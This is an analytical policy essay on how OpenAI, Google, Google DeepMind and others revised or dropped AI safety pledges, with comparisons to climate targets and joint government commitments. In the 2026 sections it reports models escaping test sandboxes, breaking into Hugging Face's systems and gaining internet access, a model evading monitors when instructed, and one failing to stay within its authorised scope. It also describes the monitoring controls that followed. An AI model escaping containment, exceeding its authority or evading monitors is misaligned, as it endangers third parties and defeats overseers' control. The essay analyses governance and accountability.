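Three hypothetical companies have safeguards that score 80, 75 and 30 out of 100. The first two have clauses like OpenAI's and cut their safeguards to 35 and 40, which are still above the careless company's 30. The careless company then loses most of the advantage in money and time that it had from doing far less than the others. If it cuts to 10 to recover that advantage, the other two can cut again, to 15 and 20. Both would still be more protective than the careless company, but all three would have weaker safeguards than it had at the start.

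The condition on overall risk should stop this, but it may not if each company looks only at its own latest adjustment. If nobody considers a 4 per cent increase in risk meaningful, five adjustments of that size could go ahead and together raise the risk by about 22 per cent (1.04⁵ ≈ 1.22).

In April 2025 this was more than a theoretical worry, because Anthropic's policy, before its rewrite around competitor scenarios, contained a similar allowance.

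OpenAI justifies the clause by saying that a rival's carelessness can raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This is a fair point about misuse. If criminals can get the same help from an unguarded model elsewhere, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing them, and it still turns away legitimate users. OpenAI also says the requirement to stay more protective is meant to avoid "a race to the bottom".

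The reasoning fails for harm that OpenAI's own models might do without being asked. If an OpenAI model escapes from a test and attacks a hospital, the hospital is no better off because another company's model could have done the same. Yet the clause covers all the safeguards that OpenAI requires "in that capability area", including those against misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions. OpenAI could have limited the clause to refusals of requests that users can easily take elsewhere.

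### What OpenAI removed or narrowed in April 2025

The second version was stricter in some respects. OpenAI made self-improvement a category of its own and introduced reports on whether safeguards work. It also stopped treating a model as less capable merely because it refused to answer, which was sensible, since users may find a way round a refusal. But the company dropped or narrowed several things:

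- It stopped tracking persuasion and said it would handle the risk through its usage rules and its investigations of misuse. Fortune described this as a move from mandatory testing to voluntary consideration.
- It moved nuclear and radiological risks to a research category, which has no High or Critical thresholds.
- It also moved a model's ability to copy itself and survive independently, and its ability to carry out long tasks without direction, to the research category.
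- It abolished the "low" and "medium" risk levels. Under the 2023 rules it could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. Now the safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk.
- It limited tracking to risks that meet five criteria. One is that the harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy, which makes it harder for gradual damage to qualify.
- It gave safety drills a lower priority.

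OpenAI argued that persuasion needs society-wide solutions and does not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, replied that the need for society to act does not excuse OpenAI from acting. He pointed to the old Critical threshold, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model, if possible, could plausibly do damage on the scale that OpenAI calls severe.

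The changelog is detailed, but its entry on the competitor clause is hard to interpret. OpenAI wrote that it had clarified its "focus on marginal risk" and its approach to "reinforcing responsible practices across the industry". A reader of the changelog alone would not learn that OpenAI could now lower its own requirements, although the announcement made this clear.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

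OpenAI does not appear to have published a third version of its Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. In May it issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws, but OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation".

Two events put pressure on OpenAI to revise the framework. In July the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, were running a cybersecurity test with their refusals turned down. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in another model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an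 era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the same day, said the company would "evolve" it.

OpenAI changed its working rules straight away. Any work that runs code written by a model now requires stronger isolation, designed so that one broken barrier does not give the model access to the internet. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) and all evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Automated detectors check the model's activity at every token, or fragment of text, and pass suspicious cases to more powerful systems. OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the most serious kind of alert is false. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. OpenAI had not previously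 monitored all such work, and according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it admitted that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

By November OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, preparing "safety cases" and holding a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that staff can now, within 35 seconds, stop a research job from producing more output.

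These rules are stricter than the April 2025 framework, which concentrates on release and requires less during the training and testing of models below the Critical level. But OpenAI announced them in blog posts, outside the framework, so it could relax them without asking the Safety Advisory Group to review a change to the framework. The competitor clause is unchanged. The November post may even be looser than the framework on one point, since OpenAI writes that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the framework the group reviews every release in scope. The wording may be softer only because the post covers a wider range of decisions, including internal research.

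There is also doubt about who applies the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team remains.

### Did the framework require the steps OpenAI took in 2026?

| Step | Date in 2026 | Required or chosen? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing Astra work that did not meet new security controls | From 7 August | Largely required, because a model forecast to reach Critical needs extra safeguards during development |
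| Pausing reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks | Announced 18 August | Mostly chosen; when safeguards seem to fail, OpenAI must review them, but no rule specifies a pause |
| Holding back the largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Partly required, since it involved future versions of Astra; OpenAI chose how long to wait |
| Designating Astra as Critical | 1 September | Required, once OpenAI judged that the evidence met the definition |
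| Restricting Astra's advanced cyber abilities to selected users | From its release on 3 September | OpenAI had to reduce the risk sufficiently, but chose this method |
| Stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days | After 20 September | Arguably required for Critical models, chosen for any others |
| Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra | September | Probably required, but OpenAI did not identify the rule |

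On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause only for those Astra activities that failed to meet the company's strengthened controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, although a White House official said OpenAI had informed the government voluntarily. It is less clear whether OpenAI met its duty to halt. It had judged Astra to be Critical only the night before, and it listed the new controls in the same announcement as the pause. If that list counts as specifying a Critical standard, the duty to halt lasted for hours at most. If not, OpenAI should have stopped all development of Astra once it made that judgment.

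In April 2025 OpenAI wrote of the Critical capability level that "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level". But when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared the model Critical, its link to the framework still led to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, which is weaker than a promise, but without the update outsiders had no published standard for Critical safeguards against which to judge the release.

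They had to rely instead on OpenAI's conclusion that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI supported this conclusion with test results. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach forbidden targets 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers instruct it to. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. The framework sets no limit on how much of this weakness is acceptable, so OpenAI could release the model and sincerely claim to have followed its rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas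 Project, a watchdog, contends that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had promised.

OpenAI acknowledged that its restrictions on Astra would also block some legitimate work by people trying to fix security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The 11-day stop in September followed another escape, in which a model in training exploited a network configuration error and gained limited internet access. For a Critical model, OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards during development, and such an escape is a good reason to think it lacked them. The framework gives no rule for when to stop after an incident or when to restart.

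OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. If a model with Critical cyber abilities had this fault, the framework would probably forbid its release until OpenAI had dealt with the risk. However, OpenAI has referred only to its "safety standards", and not naming the rule it is applying makes it easier for the company to apply a different one next time.

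OpenAI's record in 2026 is better than the competitor clause might have led a reader to fear. The company accepted delays, some of which the framework did not clearly require. But several of them followed breaches that had already drawn public scrutiny, when carrying on as before would also have hurt the company. Those delays are weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if the only reason to hold back a profitable release were a test result known only to its staff.

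### Has OpenAI used the competitor clause?

There is no public sign that OpenAI has lowered a requirement under the clause. The clause requires a public acknowledgement, and OpenAI made none in its posts explaining how it handled Astra, so if it did lower a requirement, it also broke the clause. It may still have considered rivals' models in its ordinary release decisions, which it would not have had to announce.

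In 2026, however, OpenAI says it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, even though the pause hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom. It now proposes common standards that would require each company to show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. The worry is the same as in 2025, that a careful company will lose ground to careless ones, but this remedy would raise rivals' standards instead of lowering OpenAI's. The proposal leaves open how the standards would be enforced.

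### The 20 per cent pledge

An earlier OpenAI pledge had no revision clause. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured to date, over four years. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and had never given it anything close to 20 per cent. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned that month and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it.

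The pledge looked precise but was hard to check. "To date" meant the team's share was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. If the company's supply grew to 400 units a year, the team's 5 would be only 1.25 per cent of it. OpenAI could also have planned to provide most of the 20 units near the end of the four years, in which case a small allocation in the first year would not have broken the promise. It published neither a schedule nor a running total, so the public learned of the shortfall only when insiders spoke to a reporter.

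This pledge had no revision clause, but that did not make it any firmer. OpenAI had no stated procedure for withdrawing it, and nobody had a duty to announce that the company had changed its mind.

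## Google's weapons pledge and the reputational cost of withdrawal

In June 2018 Google promised not to build AI for weapons, and in February 2025 it withdrew the promise. Anyone could understand this pledge, whereas the ones Anthropic and OpenAI changed were technical and few people outside the field had read them. That makes Google's a good first case for examining how much withdrawing a safety pledge hurts a company's reputation.

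### The promise and its removal

Google had been developing AI to analyse drone footage for the US military under a programme called Project Maven. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) traced the company's AI principles to months of internal debate about this work. The Associated Press reported in *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* that Google had confirmed only days earlier that it would not renew the contract.

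In the post announcing the principles, Google set out seven objectives and then four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technology likely to cause overall harm, unless Google believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks
- weapons, and anything else whose "principal purpose or implementation" is to injure people or directly help others to do so
- technology for "surveillance violating internationally accepted norms"
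- technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

Only the item on weapons came close to a flat ban. The first item let Google weigh the harms and benefits itself, and the last two relied on norms whose meaning governments dispute. Even under the weapons item, Google could have argued that software for picking out vehicles in drone footage did not have injury as its principal purpose, because it can be used for a rescue as well as an air strike. Google also said it would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

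The company nevertheless presented the principles as firm. It called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research", and said it took a long-term view "even if it means making short-term tradeoffs". Its revision clause was one mild phrase, "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time", which named no approver and set no notice period. Google's *AI Principles*, in a copy from May 2024, says more plainly, directly below the list, that "this list may evolve" as the company's experience deepens. A reader might have expected Google to add or revise an item, but probably not to delete all four.

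Google deleted its pledges to refuse certain applications, including weapons, on 4 February 2025. The new principles promise human oversight, due diligence and respect for international law and human rights, but they no longer name any application that Google will refuse. The company defended the change by citing global competition for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead. That is a serious argument, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons accept some version of it. But competition between countries is a different kind of reason from the one Google gave in 2018, when it reserved the right to change its approach as it learned.

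Google left the old post online and put a notice at the top: "We've made updates to our AI Principles." The notice links to the new text but doesn't mention weapons. A visitor who skips the link can read the whole ban underneath and think it still applies.

### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published the second version of its safety framework on the day the list disappeared. The policy's home page, *The Frontier Safety Framework*, lists four versions, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* records that the first covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* shows that the second added deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers did not intend.

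Google DeepMind's revision clause is loose. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) states, "We may change our approach over time", and the company expects the text "to evolve substantially". xAI used the same opening words in its own framework nine months later.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, kept this wording and changed several of the rules.

| Subject | Version 3.0 (September 2025) | Version 3.1 (April 2026) | Direction |
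|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly duty | Framework "updated at least once a year" | Framework "reviewed at least once a year" | Looser |
| Security for models that could seriously help with mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | RAND's level 2 | Level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced groups | Stricter |
| A model sets off an early warning but is still far from the danger level | Company may add further tests | Company may change the warning threshold | Looser |
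| A model could significantly undermine human control | Illustrative safeguards only | Regular risk assessments, and safeguards if internal use is too risky | Stricter |
| A model could do so even while monitored | A separate level, with safeguards still under research | No separate level | Looser |
| Release to a few trusted testers | No stated exemption from risk assessment | Company may skip the full capability assessment if it judges the risk acceptable | Looser |

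The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the update improves the framework overall, but that the new governance section is thin and the company still relies on its own judgement, which seems fair. Replacing "updated" with "reviewed" is easy to defend, since having to edit a sound policy every year would achieve little. But Google DeepMind can now finish its yearly review without publishing anything.

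The new rule on early warnings matters more. A model is supposed to reach an alert threshold before it becomes dangerous. If a model reaches one and Google DeepMind's staff conclude that it is still well short of the danger level, they can now reset the threshold. They may be right, because early tests are often crude. But Google DeepMind can make this correction as part of its response to the model in question, whereas Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to go through its formal process for changing the policy before it could resume training.

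According to the newsletter post, this was also the only version to appear without a press release. Google DeepMind (2025) instead added a note to its September announcement to explain the new "tracked" levels for risks that are significant but not severe.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI's competitor clause has conditions, including a public acknowledgement. Google DeepMind has no separate clause but reaches a similar result by comparing itself with other developers whenever it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

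For misuse, Google considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them. If those models are as capable and have few safeguards, it reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It doesn't list this comparison among the factors for safeguards on models that might accelerate AI research or escape control. This limit, which OpenAI's clause lacks, is sensible because a rival's weak safeguards don't make Google's own model any safer.

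The framework recommends a level of security against theft for each dangerous capability, but Google DeepMind may accept a lower one if it would "match or exceed" the security of comparable models. For example, the framework recommends RAND's level 4 for a model that could replace any of Google DeepMind's AI research teams at about the same cost. If rivals protected similar models only at level 2, Google DeepMind could judge level 2 adequate for its own. OpenAI's clause at least requires the company to keep its safeguards better than the rival's.

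Google DeepMind says openly that some safeguards will protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and that the whole field must adopt level 4. Thieves do gain little from stealing Google's model if they can steal an equally capable one elsewhere. But if each company waits for the others to act, each one also delays the rest.

All this wording was already in version 3.0. Because the comparison is part of the ordinary rules, Google DeepMind could lower a safeguard in response to a rival without revising the framework, and an outsider comparing versions would see no change.

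### The AI Safety Index of July 2026

In July 2026 the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine AI companies in the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds.

The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, covering 37 indicators. Not every expert graded every area, and each could weight the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades. It acknowledges that it could not verify what the companies reported about themselves.

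| Company | Previous grade | Grade in July 2026 | What reviewers counted as weakening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Replacing a unilateral pause with "consideration" of one that depends on competitors |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Leaving room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Effectively voiding pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework |
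| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Backsliding on pause commitments, with no further detail |

Of the other five, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. (OpenAI's grade appears as C in the institute's table and C+ in its text.)

The finding holds up fairly well, although it has less support than the headline suggests. In the detailed discussion, the institute attributes the judgements on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to one reviewer. OpenAI's competitor clause dates from April 2025, so it was already in force at the time of the previous edition. The charge against Meta is the vaguest, but it is consistent with Meta's removal of a sentence about stopping development from its second framework. Neither of the two latest versions of Google DeepMind's framework contains an explicit promise to pause. Version 3.1 also makes safeguards against misuse a condition of external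 release, "not internal deployment or further development". Google DeepMind does require adequate security before development continues, but it decides what is adequate.

The institute is not a neutral observer. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers have prominently voiced the same concern. Some indicators also reflect its outlook. Companies earn credit for answering the institute's own survey and for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights.

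Despite these leanings, the panel again gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and ranked it first for its safety framework. Meta's grade rose. One reviewer did write that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute urges the company to reverse it. The reviewers were judging much more than the pause, and Anthropic earned credit for detail and outside review. Even so, a company reading the results would learn that it can drop its best-known promise and still be ranked first by its strictest critics.

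Google's reputation seems to have suffered even less from dropping the weapons pledge. The institute added an indicator for military use in this edition, and reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. However, the reviewers' comments explicitly weighed the issue only for Anthropic, criticising its "questionable military engagements" even though it still refuses domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Perhaps the reviewers expected more of Anthropic, or perhaps no particular company gets the blame once every large company has dropped a ban.

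### What happened when companies missed their climate targets

There are too few AI companies to measure well how much withdrawing a pledge damages a company's reputation. Climate pledges offer a much larger sample and, like AI pledges, they are voluntary, public and easy to announce. Finnair, for example, had a target for 2020 that did not appear in its financial statements when the year arrived. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

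*Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The study counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's direct emissions or those from its purchased energy. It found that 633 companies (61 per cent) met their target and 88 (8.5 per cent) failed. The other 320 (31 per cent) never disclosed the outcome, and the study classes their targets as "disappeared".

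Some of the 320 had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, but others were probably hiding a failure. Where the researchers could calculate the result from the company's own emissions data, 63 per cent would have missed the target. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15 per cent of the disappearances happened in 2020.

The press covered three of the 88 failures and none of the 320 disappearances, less than 1 per cent of the total. The twelve companies that issued press releases about their results had all succeeded. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the companies that failed. Of these, 26 acknowledged the failure, and only 16 used plain words such as "missed".

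Jiang and her colleagues then looked for a penalty. They found no significant share price reaction over the three days around the release of the results, after allowing for normal market movements. Compared with companies that succeeded, those that failed also saw no significant worsening in press sentiment or environmental ratings after the deadline, and no significant change in the number of shareholder proposals about the environment. With only 88 failures, the researchers could have missed a small penalty, but they would probably have detected a large and general one.

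Press sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly after companies announced their targets, although share prices did not. So a company could gain credit for announcing a target and lose little by missing it. If press coverage is the measure of notice in the cost model, p was about 0.03, and a reputational loss of 200 would have an expected cost of only 7.

FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. Newspaper headlines named their failures, and over the following days FedEx's shares fell 4.2 per cent and Kraft Heinz's 5.8 per cent relative to the returns expected from market movements. Both companies faced environmental shareholder proposals the next year. These two cases are weak evidence, because other news could have moved the shares, but they suggest that investors may react when a failure becomes prominent.

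Every company whose failure the press covered had admitted that failure in its own report. The researchers worry that the public may therefore punish honest companies more than those that hide their failures. The same could happen with AI pledges. Journalists can easily report on a company that publishes a precise changelog, while one that writes "minor clarifications" may escape attention. This is a good reason to make changelogs compulsory, so that candid companies are not the only ones exposed.

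### Does a warning soften the penalty?

A revision clause warns readers that a promise may change, so they might more readily forgive a company that included one and later changed its promise. The researchers in the climate study did not test this, because they did not compare companies that had reserved the right to revise with companies that had not. The AI cases provide some evidence.

All four companies that the institute criticised had said in advance that their frameworks would change, but the reviewers still accused them of moving the goalposts. So people who read policies closely do not accept a general warning as an excuse for every revision. Their reaction probably depends on whether the change resembles the one the company warned about. Google's 2018 phrase about learning is a poor defence for removing the list altogether. It would have been a good one if Google had narrowed its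 definition of a weapon after discovering that it blocked bomb-disposal robots.

Most people who heard in 2018 that Google would not make AI for weapons never read the revision clause about its willingness to adapt. The clause can't have softened anything for them, because they didn't know it existed. It helps the company later, when a critic complains and a spokesperson can point to it.

This suits the company because it earns the goodwill of a firm promise from people who read only the headline, and it has an answer ready for the smaller number who notice the change. A warning would hurt the company only if it were prominent enough to reduce that initial goodwill. Google's critics partly provided such a warning in 2018, when Fortune put the word "vague" in its headline.

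### Which audiences can make a company pay?

Unlike climate targets, AI safety frameworks come from only about a dozen companies, and specialists compare the versions line by line, so someone will probably notice a major change. But most AI pledges also lack an end date and a single number to hit. A journalist knows when to follow up on an emissions target for 2020, but has no set date for asking whether Google DeepMind still intends to pause.

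Customers are unlikely to punish a company much for withdrawing a safety commitment. A business choosing between AI models can compare price and quality, but it can't easily value a promise about catastrophes that may never happen. Withdrawing the weapons pledge may even have won Google customers, since armed forces buy a lot of software and the large AI companies now seek their business.

Investors probably care about a pledge only when it affects money. Alphabet, Google's parent company, published its quarterly results on the day Google removed the list, so it is impossible to tell from the share price what investors thought of the decision. The climate study suggests they would have reacted little. An accident, a lost contract or a lawsuit would give them a clearer reason to care about a broken promise.

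Employees and recruits, whom the climate study did not examine, have more power. They often learn of a change without a journalist's help, and a company cannot easily replace its best researchers. The weapons pledge came out of a dispute inside Google. But their power depends partly on having a better employer to go to. An engineer who objected to military work in 2018 could threaten to leave for a company that refused it, and that threat is weaker now that the main rivals have also dropped their bans. Reviewers for the index mention dissent at Google DeepMind over military contracts, along with complaints of retaliation, but they do not link either to the removal of the list.

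Regulators, unlike the other audiences, can replace a broken promise with a law. Shirley Lu, one of the researchers behind the climate study, told Trellis that targets need agreed standards, legal enforcement, and independent experts who discuss the results, all of which financial reporting already has. Disclosure rules alone may not be enough. In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, Jiang and colleagues found that a smaller share of companies met their targets and a larger share let them disappear. They suggest that a company under pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. If so, a government that makes AI companies report on their pledges but leaves them free to delete those pledges could end up with fewer pledges.

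## Joint pledges to governments, from the White House in 2023 to the accord of 2026

A pledge that several companies make jointly to a government looks harder to change than the pledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each wrote alone and later changed. No single company controls the text, and a company that backs out would disappoint officials who may be deciding how to regulate it. Joint pledges should also ease the worry behind competitor-contingent clauses, because a company risks less by being careful if its rivals have promised the same.

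Three of the joint pledges, all voluntary, deal with severe risks from advanced models. The Biden White House obtained the first in 2023, the British and South Korean governments announced the second at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and President Trump signed the third with six companies on 29 September 2026.

### Duration, change and exit

Seven companies joined the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have outsiders help test their models for dangers, to protect unreleased weights, and to publish reports on new models. The commitments were to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, and the text provides no way to amend them or to leave. But the companies state only that they "intend" the commitments to remain in effect, so a company that changes its mind can still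 truthfully say it once intended to keep them.

The Seoul text has a proper revision clause. According to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories' approaches "may evolve in the future", and companies will then explain the change, "including their reasons, through public updates". This is the most useful of the three texts on change because outsiders can check whether a company has published a reason. The text has no end date and no procedure for leaving.

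However, the clause covers nearly everything specific in the document. It applies to the approaches "detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which include the strongest promise, not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep its risks below set thresholds. The clause leaves fixed only three broad outcomes: companies should manage risks effectively, be accountable for developing AI safely, and be appropriately transparent. One could read "approaches" more narrowly, as the methods a company uses to carry out the eight paragraphs, and the document appoints nobody to decide which reading is right. On the narrower reading, Anthropic and Meta, which both signed at Seoul, are still bound by their strongest promise to governments, even though they have removed similar promises from their own policies. On the broader reading, which fits the wording better, they only had to publish an explanation.

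The 2026 accord fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it, and the quoted passages contain no term on duration, amendment or exit. Unlike in the 2023 text, the signatories commit themselves to the accord's controls and audits "regardless of whether this is required of companies", so a new law would not end the pledge. They add that it may make sense over time to turn the steps into law.

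| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies by July 2024 | 16 companies, with four more later | Six companies and the President |
| Duration | Until regulations cover "substantially the same issues" | No end date | None in the quoted passages |
| Change | No provision | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons | None in the quoted passages |
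| Exit | No provision | No provision | None in the quoted passages |
| Who checks | Nobody | Each company reports on itself | An outside auditor, reporting to the company's board |

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories on 30 indicators, each an excerpt from the text of the eight commitments. A company earned a point for an indicator if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the excerpt described. The researchers ignored leaks and press reports.

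The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came top with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent, although Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

Early signatories tended to score higher. The six best scorers, with at least 60 per cent each, were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, all of which had signed in July 2023. The gap probably reflects differences in the kinds of companies that signed in each group, as well as how hard each one tried. Those six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum and already had large safety programmes to write about, while the second group included companies such as Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce. Wang and colleagues argue that some commitments suit such companies badly, because a company that mostly uses other people's models has few weights to protect.

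The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent. The study used three indicators: cybersecurity, detection of insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. Eleven of the 16 companies, including Meta and NVIDIA, received nothing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned all of the points awarded, about eight out of a possible 48.

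A zero in this study means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have guarded its weights. The signatories had promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and security teams have good reasons to keep their methods secret. The researchers also couldn't see warnings that companies shared privately with each other or with governments. The method can be too generous as well, because one adequate document earns the point however well the company does the work. It can't show that the pledge changed anything, since a company may have already been testing its models before 2023.

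Even with these limits, the study shows a weakness in joint pledges. Sixteen companies had made a public promise to the US government, and at the end of 2024 an outsider could not tell whether eleven of them had kept the part about theft. A company in that position hardly needs a revision clause, because it can stop doing what it promised, or never start, without changing the text. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report six months after signing, listing what they did for each commitment.

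The White House revised the text once, and the revision widened the promise. In July 2023, the commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September, when the second group joined, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best. The new wording covered the next improvement by any signatory, whereas under the July wording a company that trailed the leaders could have released one model after another without having to test any of them.

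### After the change of administration

The Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments, as Wang and colleagues point out. The commitments had never depended on the order, so their wording did not change, and the text is now on an archived copy of the Biden White House's website. But the officials who had promised to keep reminding companies of their responsibilities had left, and their successors had no stake in a promise made to the previous administration.

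Companies have since treated the 2023 commitments differently. In June 2026, OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* listed them among the foundations for a national law, stating that frontier developers "have already adopted White House voluntary commitments". OpenAI presumably meant those of 2023, since the new accord was still three months away. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, has notes showing which pledges each of its practices serves. The notes list the Seoul commitments, a G7 code of conduct and a separate White House pledge on image-based sexual abuse, but not the 2023 commitments. The omission is not a withdrawal, and Anthropic promised several of the listed practices in 2023, such as rewards for people who report flaws. But the notes don't show whether the company thinks the 2023 commitments are still in force.

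A company could argue that its 2023 promise has lapsed. Several American states now require AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois requires audits, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring. These laws overlap with the 2023 commitments on testing and public reporting, but much less with others, such as those on researching bias or marking AI-generated images. The text of the 2023 commitments does not specify whether state law counts as "regulations", whether one commitment can lapse while the rest continue, or who decides.

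The argument matters less for companies that also signed at Seoul, including all seven from July 2023. In the Seoul text they affirmed a list of "current best practices" that repeats all eight White House commitments in shortened form, without the condition about regulation. The substance of the 2023 promise has therefore lasted longer than the government that obtained it, mainly because companies repeated it to other governments in a text that no single company can change by revising its own policy.

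### Seoul and the duty to have a framework

The Seoul signatories had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from the weeks after the summit, lists eleven companies with a framework. Ten were among the original sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, although xAI had published only a draft. The eleventh, Magic, joined later.

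Seven signatories had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR also did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. NVIDIA published a framework later in 2025, but ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories still had none by METR's count.

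These companies seem to have faced few consequences for being late. The Seoul text sets no penalty and makes no government responsible for following up with late companies. Mistral received a failing grade from the Future of Life Institute in July 2026, but so did xAI, which had published a framework. The White House accepted NVIDIA's signature on the next joint pledge even though NVIDIA had missed the deadline.

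Still, the deadline probably did some good. Only three of the signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, seem to have had a framework when the companies met in Seoul. Nine months later, eleven did. Some of the others might have written one anyway, but a fixed date and a published list of names made it easy to see who had not. That is an advantage over the 2023 commitments, most of which were harder for outsiders to check.

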